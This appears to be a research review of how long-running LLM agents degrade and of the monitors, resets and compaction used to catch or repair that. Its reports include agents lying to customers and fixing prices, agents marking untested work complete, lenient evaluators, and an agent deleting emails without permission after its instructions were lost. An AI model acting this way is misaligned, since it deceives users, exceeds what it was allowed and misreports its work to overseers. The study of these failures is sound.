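Among answers from the same model at the same difficulty, those that expressed the worry were 15.3 percentage points less accurate. Correct answers that expressed it were about 2,300 tokens longer. The researchers argue that models give up because they overestimate how many tokens a solution needs. Models that expressed the worry overestimated by about 24%, and the others underestimated by 19%. But the researchers asked for these estimates after the model had answered, and a model that has just called a puzzle too long is likely to give a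 high estimate, regardless of why it gave up.

They also trained a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, on correct solutions that contained no such worry. On seven-disk puzzles, a size not included in its training, the detected rate of worry fell from 63% to 34%. The model solved two of 30 puzzles (6.7%), up from one (3.3%). Most of the puzzles it used to abandon were apparently too hard for it anyway. Accuracy rose more on a different task, finding the shortest path through a small grid, from 3.3% to 30%. Most of that gain didn't come from excluding worry, since training on all correct solutions, including those that contained it, raised accuracy to 23.3%.

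### Breakdowns at the vending machine

A session can also go wrong more dramatically. *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, had agents run a simulated vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying a small daily fee. Each of these jobs is easy, so a decline is more likely to reflect trouble staying coherent than a lack of skill. A full run takes more than 20 million tokens, far more than any context window holds, so the oldest messages drop out as new ones arrive.

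The best models of early 2025 made money in most runs, but every model had some runs that failed. These failures often began with an ordinary mistake, such as assuming that an order had arrived when it was still on its way. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to restock the machine after such a mistake and decided to close the business. When the simulation kept charging its $2 daily fee, the agent reported this to the FBI as a financial crime. Agents rarely recovered from such failures.

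Backlund and Petersson checked whether the breakdowns coincided with the point at which the context became full, and found no clear correlation. That counts against the idea that an agent copes until its memory runs out. Length could still matter, because a longer run gives an agent more chances to make the mistake that starts a breakdown. A constant risk per day would produce the same pattern. To test whether the agent also gets worse at recovering as a run goes on, someone could plant the same delivery mistake on day 10 and on day 100 and see whether the agent recovers less often on day 100.

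Newer models do much better. Andon Labs later built a second version, which *AutoVend* (2026) says extends the job to a simulated year. In February 2026 the company reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had turned a starting balance of 500 dollars into about 8,000 on average. It also reported that the model had fixed prices with competitors and lied to customers about refunds. The instructions told the model to do whatever it took to maximise its balance, so it was still pursuing its goal when it misbehaved.

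A final balance is a crude measure of decline, because an agent could earn most of its money in the spring and perform poorly in the autumn. *AutoVend* notes more generally that final outcomes reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. Weekly profits under constant demand would be more informative.

### Persona drift

Developers train a model to have a certain character, usually that of a helpful and fairly even-tempered assistant. Persona drift is a change in that character during a session.

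Early work attributed the drift to the length of the conversation. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024), Kenneth Li and colleagues had two chatbots talk to each other, each with its own instruction about how to behave. The models, LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5, followed their instructions noticeably less within eight rounds. The researchers also found that the share of attention on the opening instruction shrank as the conversation grew, and proposed this as the cause. This is the dilution described earlier, applied to an instruction instead of a fact. But these models are several generations old, and the conversation added new content as well as length, so the content may also have contributed to the drift.

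*The Assistant Axis* (2026), by Christina Lu and colleagues, looks for a model's character in its activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers produce as it processes text. The researchers had three open models play hundreds of characters, such as a consultant, a ghost or a bohemian, and recorded the average activations for each. They then compared these with each model's activations when it answered as itself. The characters differed mainly in how much they resembled the ordinary assistant.

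This gives a direction in the space of activations, the Assistant Axis. If v is that direction, scaled to length 1, and a is the model's current activations, then

position on the axis = a · v

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. A high value means the model is close to its usual character. Changing the activations to lower this value made models more willing to claim to be somebody else, and lowering it a lot often produced a mystical, theatrical style.

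Lu and colleagues then tracked the models' position on the axis through long simulated conversations. The models stayed close to the assistant end when helping with coding and writing, but moved away from it when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed them to reflect on their own nature. If the number of turns were the main cause, the coding conversations should have drifted too. The user's latest message also predicted well where the next reply would fall on the axis, which again suggests that content matters more than length.

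Agents' sessions generally look more like the coding conversations than the therapeutic ones, so the finding is mildly reassuring for them, though less so for an agent that answers distressed customers. Models played the users in these conversations, and real people may take a conversation in directions that simulated users don't.

The same measurement offers a way to hold the character steady. The researchers chose a minimum position, m, within the model's normal range. Whenever the position falls below m, the software adds just enough of v to bring it back:

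new activations = a + (m − a · v) × v

Otherwise it changes nothing. This capping roughly halved the rate of harmful replies to prompts that try to talk a model into a dangerous persona, with little or no loss on tests of ability. In one conversation, a user became convinced that the model was becoming conscious. The uncapped model encouraged this belief, while the capped one stayed cautious. Capping acts on the model's state at each moment and needs no reset, but it requires access to the activations, which outside users of commercial models don't have.

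OpenAI acknowledged a related problem in ChatGPT in August 2025. In a statement about people who turn to ChatGPT in a crisis, the company said that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. For example, the model may correctly point to a suicide hotline at first, but after many messages give an answthat the safeguards should have prevented.

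The statement gives length as the cause, but it contains no data, and the example doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of content. A person who talks to a chatbot for weeks about suicide also supplies the kind of content that moved the models in Lu's study. OpenAI could separate the two effects by placing the same late messages after a long conversation about a neutral topic such as cooking.

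### Goal drift

A change of goal is potentially more serious than a change of manner, because an agent could work skilfully towards the wrong end. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested for this in a simulated stock-trading job. An agent received a goal in its opening instructions and then met pressure towards a competing one. In some versions it first had to pursue another goal for a while as a means to the real one, such as building up profits before spending them on its assigned cause. The researchers measured drift by comparing the agent's choices with a neutral baseline.

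All the agents drifted from their goals to some degree, and they drifted more over long periods and under deliberate pressure. The amount of drift varied widely between agents. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a supporting harness, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

Follow-up tests suggested that agents became more prone to copy patterns as their context grew. An agent that has bought profitable shares fifty times is likely to buy them again, even after its instructions require something else. If this explanation is right, a long history does harm only when its examples conflict with the agent's real goal, and a short history contains too few examples to form a pattern. Fifty trades in line with that goal should make the agent more likely to keep pursuing it.

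*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested newer models in the same trading environment. On their own, these models mostly kept to their goals, even under pressure. But when they started with the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted, many continued in its direction, and the size of the effect varied a lot between model families. As with the planted mistakes in Sinha's running sums, the change came from a bad example in the context rather than from the models' own long sessions.

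The result also matters for harness design because some systems use a cheap model for routine work and pass the session to a stronger one when the cheap model gets stuck. The stronger model receives the existing context and may adopt the wrong goal from it.

### Does drift keep growing?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that something pulls an agent back as it drifts from its goal, so a long session does not have to end badly. At each turn, they measured drift as the gap between a model's next-token probabilities and those of a reference model that stayed on the goal. The gap grew at first, then fluctuated randomly around a stable level.

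An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that every turn adds 1 unit of drift, and that a fifth of the existing drift disappears each turn because the instructions are still in the context:

drift next turn = 0.8 × drift now + 1

Starting from zero, drift reaches 3.4 after 5 turns, 4.5 after 10 and 4.9 after 20. It never passes 5, because at that level the loss of a fifth cancels the unit added each turn. Halving the amount added per turn also halves the final level, to 2.5. Dongre and colleagues found that reminding the model of its goal lowered the level at which drift settled.

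In the Pennsylvania sleep experiment, by contrast, people's lapses were still increasing after 14 short nights. If agents' drift generally levels off, a time limit makes little sense as a remedy, because an agent would have drifted no further by turn 200 than by turn 50. A reminder would use fewer resources and keep the agent's context intact.

The evidence for this is thin, however. The experiments used rewriting exercises and τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, and both are very short compared with a day of agent work. The τ-bench experiments also measured drift in the model playing the customer, not in the agent serving it. A stable average could hide rare runs that go badly wrong, as the vending machine runs did. And even if drift levels off, it could do so at a point where the agent ignores half its instructions, which would still be unacceptable to its user.

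## Can a degraded state be detected while the agent is running?

The vending machine breakdowns didn't come at a fixed point in a run, so catching one requires a monitor, which is software that watches for breakdowns while the agent is running. If the monitor gives a warning early enough, the harness can reset the agent or call a person before the agent spoils more work.

A monitor also has to avoid false alarms, which is hard in long sessions. If each step has an independent 1% chance of triggering a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a healthy session of 200 steps is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%.

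### The Fatigue Index

Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, propose a score that software can compute while a model is writing. This Fatigue Index combines three signals. A model that neglects its instructions should give them less attention. If it is stuck in a loop, it should be too sure of its next token. And if it has wandered off the task, its hidden state (the activations of its last layer) should have moved away from where it started. A formula turns each signal into a penalty between 0 and 1:

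| Signal | What it measures | Penalty | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to the prompt, A | Share of last-layer attention on the first 64 tokens of the prompt | 1 − A | 0.40 |
| Entropy, E | How evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens | 0 from 3.8 to 5.0; (3.8 − E) ÷ 3.8 below that; growing with E above it | 0.35 |
| Drift, D | Distance of the hidden state from its position at the end of the prompt | D ÷ a fixed cap, at most 1 | 0.25 |

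The index is the weighted sum:

Fatigue Index = 0.40 × attention penalty + 0.35 × entropy penalty + 0.25 × drift penalty

Suppose the model gives the prompt 10% of its attention, the entropy is 1.9 and the drift is 60% of the cap. The penalties are then 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6, and the index is 0.36 + 0.175 + 0.15 = 0.685. The alarm turns on at 0.50, so it would sound here. It turns off only when the index falls to 0.40, which keeps it from switching on and off repeatedly when the index hovers around 0.50. The software averages the index over a short window before checking it against these thresholds.

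### What the index detects

Marwah and colleagues ran their main tests on OPT-2.7B, a small open model, using 27,405 answers to questions from three standard datasets. The index correlated with the share of repeated text in an answer at between 0.82 and 0.86. (The paper's abstract gives 0.94, which is higher than any figure in its tables.)

They also tested how well the index picks out the quarter of answers with the most repetition. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen other one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. On one dataset the results were:

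| Score used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Fatigue Index | 0.976 |
| Entropy alone | 0.954 |
| Drift alone | 0.929 |
| Attention alone | 0.307 |

The index detects repetition well, but entropy alone does nearly as well. Marwah and colleagues acknowledge that some correlation is inevitable, because repetitive text is easy to predict and so has low entropy. Anyone can also detect repetition without access to the model's internals, by looking for repeated phrases in the output. The index would be worth computing if it gave an early warning, but over the first 20 tokens its correlation with repetition was only about 0.4.

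Attention scored 0.307, well below chance, which means that the model gave the prompt more attention in the most repetitive answers, not less. Even so, attention has the largest weight in the index. The stated reason is that attention to the prompt reflects how well a model follows instructions, but the experiments didn't test that. A broad range of weights detected repetition well, so the exact values matter little for that purpose.

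The alarm threshold is a bigger problem, because the index averaged between 0.81 and 0.83 on the three datasets, far above the threshold of 0.50. It rose sharply within the first five tokens of an answer and then slowly towards 0.94. In a typical answer, the alarm would therefore come on almost at once and stay on, whether or not the answer was bad. Using two thresholds reduced the alarm's switching from about 20 times per answer to about 1.5, but an alarm that is nearly always on would also switch rarely. Marwah and colleagues don't report how often the alarm comes on during good answers.

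The formula makes high readings likely. With a prompt of 1,446 tokens, attention to the prompt was close to zero from the start, which alone adds almost 0.40. Any entropy below about 2.7 then adds the remaining 0.10, even without drift. Of the nine models the researchers measured, four had an average entropy below 2.7, and all nine were below 3.8, the bottom of the supposedly healthy range. If the researchers used natural logarithms, as is usual, an entropy of 3.8 is the uncertainty of choosing among about 45 equally likely tokens, and a model that can answer correctly should often have much lower entropy than that.

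An agent's context is usually far longer than 1,446 tokens, so its attention penalty might stay near the maximum throughout a session, whatever the agent's condition. Nobody has tested this, because the experiments used question answering with outputs of at most 120 tokens, and models of 1 to 13 billion parameters. Marwah and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They describe the index as a correlational signal of risk and the word "fatigue" as "an intentional analogy", and warn against treating it as evidence of awareness.

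The index's readings depend heavily on its settings. *Chatsparent* (Marwah, Pallagani and colleagues, 2026), an earlier demonstration of the index, set the healthy range for entropy at 1.5 to 3.0, which doesn't overlap with the range in the later version. An entropy of 2.5 carried no penalty in the demonstration but would carry one of 0.34 in the later version. The demonstration also let users try remedies, such as inserting the prompt again or pausing for a self-check. On a single question put to Falcon-7B-Instruct, the remedies lowered the average index from 0.36 to between 0.31 and 0.34. One of the best adjusted the randomness of token selection to steer entropy towards 2.8, inside the healthy range. That lowers the index almost by definition, so the lower reading doesn't show that the answer improved.

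### A second model, or a probe

In *The Cognitive Companion*, Khan and Khan (2026) built two monitors for agents that work through a problem in steps. They tested the monitors mainly on Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model. At every second step, one monitor uses a separate call to the same model to check the agent's last three steps and classify the agent as on track, looping, drifting or stuck. If it detects a problem, the monitor writes short guidance, which the software adds to the agent's context.

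The other version replaces the extra call with a probe, a simple classifier that uses the hidden states at layer 28 to estimate whether the agent is degraded. Its best AUROC was 0.840, but on only 35 examples, 10 of them degraded. The labels came from the first monitor, so the score measures how well the probe agrees with that monitor, which may be wrong. Layer 28 was also the best of four layers tried, and picking the best of four with so few examples tends to inflate the score. A second round of data collection yielded only three degraded examples, too few to calculate a score. Khan and Khan report no false-alarm rate for either version.

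Six tasks, ranging from the liar paradox to choosing a database, tested whether the monitors improved the work. Quality rose by an average of 0.47 standard deviations with the probe and 0.05 with the monitor that calls the model. Most of the probe's gain came from the liar paradox, and without that task its average gain was 0.16. On one philosophical puzzle, quality fell by 0.82 with either monitor. Each figure is based on three runs per condition, and Gemma graded its own answers.

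In some runs a monitor never intervened, yet the answers were as good as or better than those without a monitor. Khan and Khan tentatively call this a "presence effect". But a monitor that doesn't intervene adds nothing to the agent's context, so chance or biased grading, which they also list as possible explanations, is much more likely. If noise can produce these gains, it may also have produced some of the others. They present the work as a feasibility study, and each run had only six steps, so it can't show whether either monitor would detect a decline over hundreds of steps.

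### Watching what the agent does

Most users of commercial models can't read hidden states, but they can log an agent's behaviour. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists signs that a context is getting too full. The agent retries approaches it had already recorded as failures, makes less precise tool requests, and gives shorter, less coherent replies. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports a sign that is easier to count: a reply that the harness can't read as a valid action. This happened in 21% of runs, and more often in longer ones. Agents' first errors also tended to come early, and their accuracy didn't recover afterwards, so anyone who waits for the final result learns of the failure long after it began.

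Many monitors look only at recent steps. *Sentry* (2026), for example, describes one that checks the last five rounds of reasoning, action and result for repetition, lack of progress and unsupported claims. Five rounds are enough to reveal a loop, but they can't show that an agent has become slightly worse than it was 200 steps ago.

Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, tried to catch slower changes by adding up small deviations. The monitor learns from healthy runs to predict the next step's record, which includes features of the text, the action taken and any errors. It then keeps a running total of how far each step departs from the prediction:

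new total = old total + surprise − allowance (never below 0)

Suppose the allowance is 0.5 and the alarm sounds when the total reaches 5. A single surprise of 3 raises the total to 2.5, and five steps with zero surprise bring it back to zero. But a surprise of 1 at every step adds 0.5 each time, so the alarm sounds after ten steps.

Dubey collected 2,823 runs with three small open models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and planted faults in many of them at known steps. The monitor caught between 48% and 100% of loops, depending on the dataset, and usually between 66% and 86% of sudden changes of goal. It missed slow changes of goal, as did every other monitor of this type that Dubey tried, because each step was close to what could be predicted from the previous ones. This is a serious weakness in a fatigue monitor, since fatigue normally builds up slowly.

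The monitor also needed separate training for each agent. After training on runs by Qwen 2.5 7B, it raised false alarms in 75% of healthy runs by Llama 3.1 8B and did no better than chance at telling good runs from bad. Retrained on Llama's runs, it reached an AUROC of 0.885. A company that changes models every few months would have to collect new healthy runs each time.

Simple checks on the work did better than the monitor. One check recalculated the agent's stated total from the tool results that it had received, and another confirmed that it had made every tool call the task required. Dubey compared them on the same runs:

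| Method | Failures caught | False alarms in healthy runs |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical monitor | 54% | 11 of 63 |
| Check on totals | 60% | 0 of 63 |
| Both checks | 96% | 0 of 63 |

Dubey had written the checks after looking at failures in these runs, but they also worked on 120 new runs, where the two together caught 93% of failures with no false alarms. In a separate test, a language model used as a judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did less well, catching 55% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It caught every change of goal but only 18% of cases in which the agent had received corrupted data.

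The checks also helped repair failed runs. Returning a run to its last fact-gathering step and telling the agent which check had failed rescued 45% of them, compared with 16% for simply retrying from the same point.

These checks flag errors in the same way whether the agent is fresh or degraded. That is enough for someone who only wants the right total, but an engineer can't use them to tell whether the agent is in a degraded state.

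### Checking the records

StateWise, a system that Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026) built for coding agents, examines the information an agent relies on when it acts. For example, an agent may overwrite a branch of the code because of a note from last month that the branch is unprotected, although the rules have since changed.

Before the agent takes an action with outside effects, StateWise changes or removes one stored record at a time and has the agent plan again. If the plan changes, the action depends on that record. StateWise then checks the record against the current environment or, if only a person would know, asks the developer. It saves any correction for later tasks. The agent then makes a new plan from the corrected records, and that plan must pass a final check.

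The researchers tested this on 150 cases with GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Condition | Correct and safe | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| All records correct | 80.7% | 0% |
| One record wrong | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| That record removed | 45.3% | 9.3% |
| One record wrong, with StateWise | 93.3% | 0% |

The agent did better with StateWise and a wrong record than with correct records and no StateWise, so some of the gain must come from something other than undoing the damage, presumably the extra verification. Peng and colleagues tested StateWise only with flawed stored information, and their results don't show how often it would delay an agent whose records were sound.

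StateWise addresses an agent's reliance on outdated information. It works equally well on an agent that started a minute ago, and it would miss an agent that reasons badly from correct records. Reliance on outdated information seems to be common. A sample of 100 real coding sessions contained 40 apparent cases in which old information kept guiding an agent despite evidence against it.

### A vigilance test for agents

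Agents can also take short standard tests while they work, much as tired people take the vigilance test.

In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) do something similar with AgingBench, a benchmark for assistants that keep a memory over many conversations. A typical history has 50 conversations and about 122,000 tokens. The user states the relevant facts in the first eight conversations, and the later ones add similar facts about other people. At each of ten checkpoints, the software freezes the memory, gives the assistant the same questions about the user, and scores the answers against a key.

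When the agent had the whole history in its context, the share of facts it got right changed as follows:

| Model | After 8 conversations | After 50 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 93% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 100% | 94% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 97% | 97% |

The recent models hardly declined. But GPT-6 Luna's score fell from 99% to 62% when it had to search a store of old conversations. The store still held every fact, but even a more capable model can't use facts that the search doesn't return.

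An observer reading the replies would probably not have noticed these failures. Agents that searched a store rarely said they didn't know, and increasingly gave a fact about somebody else. In one history, a user mentioned being loyal to the cosmetics brand VelvetEssence. An agent running on GPT-4o mini, which kept its own notes, named the brand correctly at the first checkpoint. By the twelfth conversation it was naming a neighbour's brand, even though the right note was still there. After the twenty-fourth, it deleted 86 notes in one update and kept 5, and it ended up confidently naming a roommate's favourite brand.

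Direct questions may make an agent look better than it is. When Zhu and colleagues instead asked for work that depended on the same fact, such as an email to "my gym", accuracy was lower than with direct questions from the earliest checkpoints. Most of the wrong drafts still looked complete.

AgingBench mostly measures what happens to stored memories between conversations, so its results are less informative about a single long session. Testing an agent partway through a session is difficult because the test stays in the context and might distract the agent or give it practice. *ContextEcho* (2026) avoids this by copying the session, testing the copy and then deleting it, so the original agent continues undisturbed. The method worked at 12 points in a coding session of up to 9,643 steps.

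If the questions are too easy, every agent gets them all right and the test shows nothing. For this reason, *CTXAgent* (2026) rejects questions that an agent can answer with a single command. Instead, it plants facts in coding sessions and asks the agent to recall them from memory between 3 and 200 turns later, noting whether a compaction happened in between. Recall questions like these can reveal lost information. Checking for a more general impairment would also require several types of unrelated problems, since the model in Serval's experiments lost one ability and kept others.

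A test also needs enough questions to distinguish degradation from chance. Suppose a fresh agent gets 90% right and a degraded one 80%. With 20 questions, chance alone typically moves each score by 7 to 9 points, which is about as large as the difference between them. With 200 questions, it moves each score by 2 or 3 points. Copies of the agent can answer all 200 at the same time, so the agent wouldn't have to wait, but the extra computing costs money.

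The methods differ greatly in what they require:

| Method | Access needed | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue Index | Token probabilities, attention weights and hidden states | Described as negligible |
| Cognitive Companion, probe | Hidden states | None measured |
| Cognitive Companion, second call | The agent's text | About 11% of running time |
| Dubey's statistical monitor | A log of every step, and healthy runs to learn from | Under a millisecond per step |
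| Dubey's checks | Tool results, and a list of required calls | No extra model calls |
| StateWise | Stored records, planned actions and the environment | Extra planning calls, number not reported |
| AgingBench | The agent's memory, and an answer key | Roughly $0.06 to $1 per history, including building the memory |
| Test on a copy of the session | The full context, and an answer key | Depends on the number of questions |

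Tracking a model's position on the Assistant Axis would also require access to its activations. Somebody who rents a commercial model can therefore use only the methods that work from text, logs and files. This limit may matter little in some cases. When Dubey removed token probabilities from the monitor's data, its performance didn't change.

### Can agents report their own decline?

Asking the agent how it is doing would be simpler than any of these methods. When someone claims that a model monitors itself, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) suggests asking what exactly it monitors, how we know, and whether it uses the result to decide what to do next. For many systems, the evidence of self-monitoring is weak. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) lists several in which agents monitor their own reasoning and actions, but such a system can improve results just by adding another round of checking,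 even if the agent's reports about itself are inaccurate.

*Beyond Confidence* (2026) describes mixed evidence on whether models can accurately report their own states. In one experiment, inserting a known concept into a model's activations influenced what the model reported about itself. Other experiments found that models can predict their own behaviour better than other models can. But models failed to identify how much randomness the software used to select their tokens, and most couldn't estimate the probabilities they assign to a piece of text any better than another model could.

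Those experiments didn't involve long sessions, where the evidence is less encouraging. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was consistently wrong about how much of its context window was left, and the agents in AgingBench gave wrong answers without any sign of doubt. Peng and colleagues also tested a method in which the agent asks the user for help when it is uncertain. When the agent started from a wrong record, it got 9.4% of tasks right with this method, compared with 90.6% for StateWise. An agent that trusts an out-of-date note has no reason to be uncertain, so it doesn't ask. Telling the agent to look for outdated information helped only a little. It looked in 105 of 150 cases and got 42% of all 150 right.

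The agent also has less private knowledge of its own state than a tired person does. People can feel sleepy before anybody else notices, because the feeling comes from a body that others can't inspect. But a second model can read the agent's context and inspect the same files. A useful experiment would have both models predict, every 50 steps, whether the agent's next step will succeed. If the second model's predictions were as good as the agent's, there would be little point in asking the agent.

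## Does a reset restore performance as rest does?

When a monitor detects that an agent is in a degraded state, the harness usually resets it. Rest acts on a person's body and leaves what they know largely intact, but a reset discards some of the information the agent was working from. Its effect therefore depends on what the harness discards and whether that information was causing the problem.

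### What a harness can reset

A harness can clear the context and the working environment (the files, running programs and stored data) separately, which gives four options:

| | Leave the environment alone | Restore an earlier environment |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep the context** | The agent carries on | The agent remembers its work but has to redo some of it |
| **Clear the context** | A fresh agent inherits the work | The job starts again |

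Anthropic built its hosting service for agents around this separation. The agent's code runs in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. If the sandbox fails, the model gets an error message and can try again in a new one without losing its context. A log stored outside the harness records every event in a session, so if the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last event.

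In practice, most resets clear the context and leave the environment unchanged. The drawback is that the new session starts without any information about what the old one was doing.

### A fresh session with written notes

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, from November 2025, describes a harness that uses notes to handle resets. According to the summary of the post in *Seven Mental · 心智七篇*, the first session is only for setup. The agent writes a script that starts the project's software, creates a progress file, lists more than 200 features that the finished program should have, and saves a first version of the code.

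In every later session, the agent reads the progress file and the history of saved changes to find out where the work stands. It picks one feature, builds it completely, tests it in a web browser, saves the code and marks the feature as passing. It may change nothing else in the feature list, which stops it from altering what it was asked to build.

Anthropic designed the routine after watching agents fail without it. Another summary, *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, describes agents that tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway, leaving broken code and no explanation. Others marked features as complete without testing them properly. In some later sessions, agents saw that a lot of work existed and declared the project finished. A reset makes this last mistake more likely, because a fresh agent sees a half-built program and has no memory of the plan.

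### Ways to shorten a context

Compaction needs no such preparation. The harness counts the tokens in the context after each turn. When the count reaches a threshold, typically 90 to 95% of the context window, it prompts the model to summarise its work so far. The harness then discards the transcript and starts a new context containing the standing instructions, the summary and a request to continue.

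A harness can also delete old tool results, such as the contents of files the agent read hours ago. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested a version that keeps the most recent 40,000 tokens of results and replaces older ones with a short placeholder. The agent can still see that it opened a file but not what was in it. Deleting results this way needs no extra call to the model and removes many of the outdated results that can distract the agent, but it doesn't remove mistakes in the agent's own messages.

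Another option is to keep the context from filling up. The main agent hands part of the job to a subagent, a fresh copy with its own context, and gets back only the result. Anthropic recommends this alongside compaction and deletion in its guide for developers. A subagent might read fifty web pages and return a single paragraph. The main agent then has to rely on that paragraph, since it never saw the pages.

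### Resets and compaction in practice

As described earlier, Anthropic's engineers used full resets to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from rushing to finish, because compaction didn't give the model a clean slate. In a March 2026 post, Anthropic says that resets made the harness more complicated, used more tokens and slowed the work down, and that they succeeded only if the notes contained enough for the next session.

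The newer models needed fewer interruptions. With Opus 4.5, which no longer rushed, compaction was enough. With Opus 4.6, the engineers also stopped dividing the work into short stages, and the coding agent still worked coherently for more than two hours. But this evidence comes from a handful of projects, and the engineers didn't publish a controlled comparison of resets with compaction.

They still used fresh agents as judges, because agents tended to praise their own work even when it was obviously mediocre. A separate evaluator clicked through the finished program and reported faults. In one comparison, a single agent built a tool for making video games, but the games didn't respond to the controls. A planner, a builder and an evaluator working together produced a playable game at more than 20 times the cost. That was only one pair of runs, and the extra spending may have mattered as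 much as the evaluator.

Early versions of the evaluators found real faults, then reasoned their way into approving the work anyway. They hadn't written the program, so attachment to their own earlier output can't explain the leniency. It probably came from the model itself, which a reset doesn't change. The engineers reduced the leniency by rewriting the evaluator's instructions over several rounds.

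### Does compaction restore performance?

If a long context makes an agent perform worse and compaction reduces that effect, an agent that compacts early should do better than one that compacts late. Salle and colleagues tested this on three sets of long tasks: reproducing research papers, rebuilding existing programs and training small AI models. They varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. On average, the OpenAI models compacted 15 to 28 times per run at the lowest threshold and about once or twice at the highest.

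Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each scored about the same at every compaction threshold, with no gain from compacting early and no loss from compacting repeatedly. Both models have windows of about a million tokens, so even at the highest threshold the context was less than 40% full. Compaction might help more when the context is nearly full. The researchers also used only a few tasks and ran each one twice per setting, so they could easily have missed a small effect.

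GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller context window, got worse with more frequent compaction. On the research papers, it scored about 0.60 out of 1 with compaction thresholds of 260,000 tokens and above, but 0.38 at 160,000. Its scores began to fall after about eight compactions. For this model, any benefit from a shorter context was smaller than the harm from losing information.

The quality of the summary also mattered. When Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, wrote the summaries, GPT-5.4's score on the research papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43 and GPT-5.3-Codex's fell from 0.38 to 0.18. Opus 4.6's score did not measurably fall, possibly because Anthropic makes both Opus and Haiku.

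*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) identifies the basic risk that discarded information no longer reaches the model in later steps. Anthropic's hosting service lets a model reread any part of the full session log, but access to a copy may not be enough. When Salle and colleagues saved the whole transcript to a file and told the agent where it was, no model clearly improved, and GPT-5.3-Codex fell to about 0.24. This is probably because an agent has to realise that something is missing before it looks for it.

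### Lost instructions

Task scores can stay level while the agent loses the rules it is supposed to follow. In the program-rebuilding tasks, the opening message forbids the agent to copy the original program or use the internet, and requires an original implementation. These three rules appear nowhere else, so the agent keeps them only if each summary repeats them. Although the summary request explicitly called for constraints that should persist, the average summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules at the first compaction, 1.93 by the tenth and 2.65 by the thirtieth.

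Models differed widely around these averages. Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules per summary on average and never omitted all three, while GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. Models also compacted at different rates, so the late figures may come from a different mix of models than the early ones, which could exaggerate the rise. Omissions probably still accumulate to some extent, because the model writes each new summary partly from the previous one and nothing restores an omitted rule.

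The omissions didn't start the cheating in these runs, because the agents that cheated had begun before the first compaction. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found clearer evidence of harm when they recreated an incident from February 2026. Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, had told the agent OpenClaw to confirm before acting, then watched it delete emails from Yue's inbox.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which an agent using the open model gpt-oss-120b reviewed an inbox and suggested emails to delete. The user had instructed it not to act until told to. After 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted the context and sent a message such as "continue", which gave no permission to delete. The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions.

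The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%), so losing the instruction was very probably the main cause of the deletions. Repeating the instruction straight after compaction reduced the sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Keeping a rule in the context helps a lot but doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it.

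Wang and colleagues then placed single instructions of this kind in much larger sets of transcripts. The compaction methods they tested kept 17% of these instructions on average. But Salle and colleagues found that summaries of 44 real coding sessions kept 81% of the users' 269 requirements.

The two figures measure different things. Most of Wang's tests used small or open models, and the researchers inserted the instructions into existing transcripts, many of which they had made by joining separate conversations on similar topics. The 81%, on the other hand, includes many descriptions of what to build, which summaries rarely omit:

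| Type of instruction in real coding sessions | Share omitted |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What not to do or touch | 36.8% |

The real coding sessions are probably the better guide to leading agents, and they suggest that compaction loses more than a third of prohibitions. Salle and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. A model's summary includes what it needs to continue the job, and it can continue without a list of what to avoid. An agent can also read its own files to find out what it is building, but it usually can't recover a prohibition that way.

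A small change to the harness keeps most standing instructions from being lost in summaries. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and copy any standing instruction into a separate list, which the harness attached to every summary. The small model caught more than 90% of the instructions. In a test with two possible actions, models chose the permitted one 93 to 96% of the time with the list, and about 54% without it.

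### Resetting the environment instead

The opposite kind of reset keeps the conversation and clears the environment. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests this on data analysis. Its benchmark, LongDS, has 68 jobs based on public analyses from the data science site Kaggle, with 2,225 requests in total, or about 33 per job. The agent writes code in a notebook that keeps its variables and tables between requests.

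Later requests depend on earlier ones. A user might define highly active customers as those with at least 10 sessions, raise the cutoff to 20 a few requests later, and eventually ask for a result under the original definition. The agent has to keep track of which definition applies.

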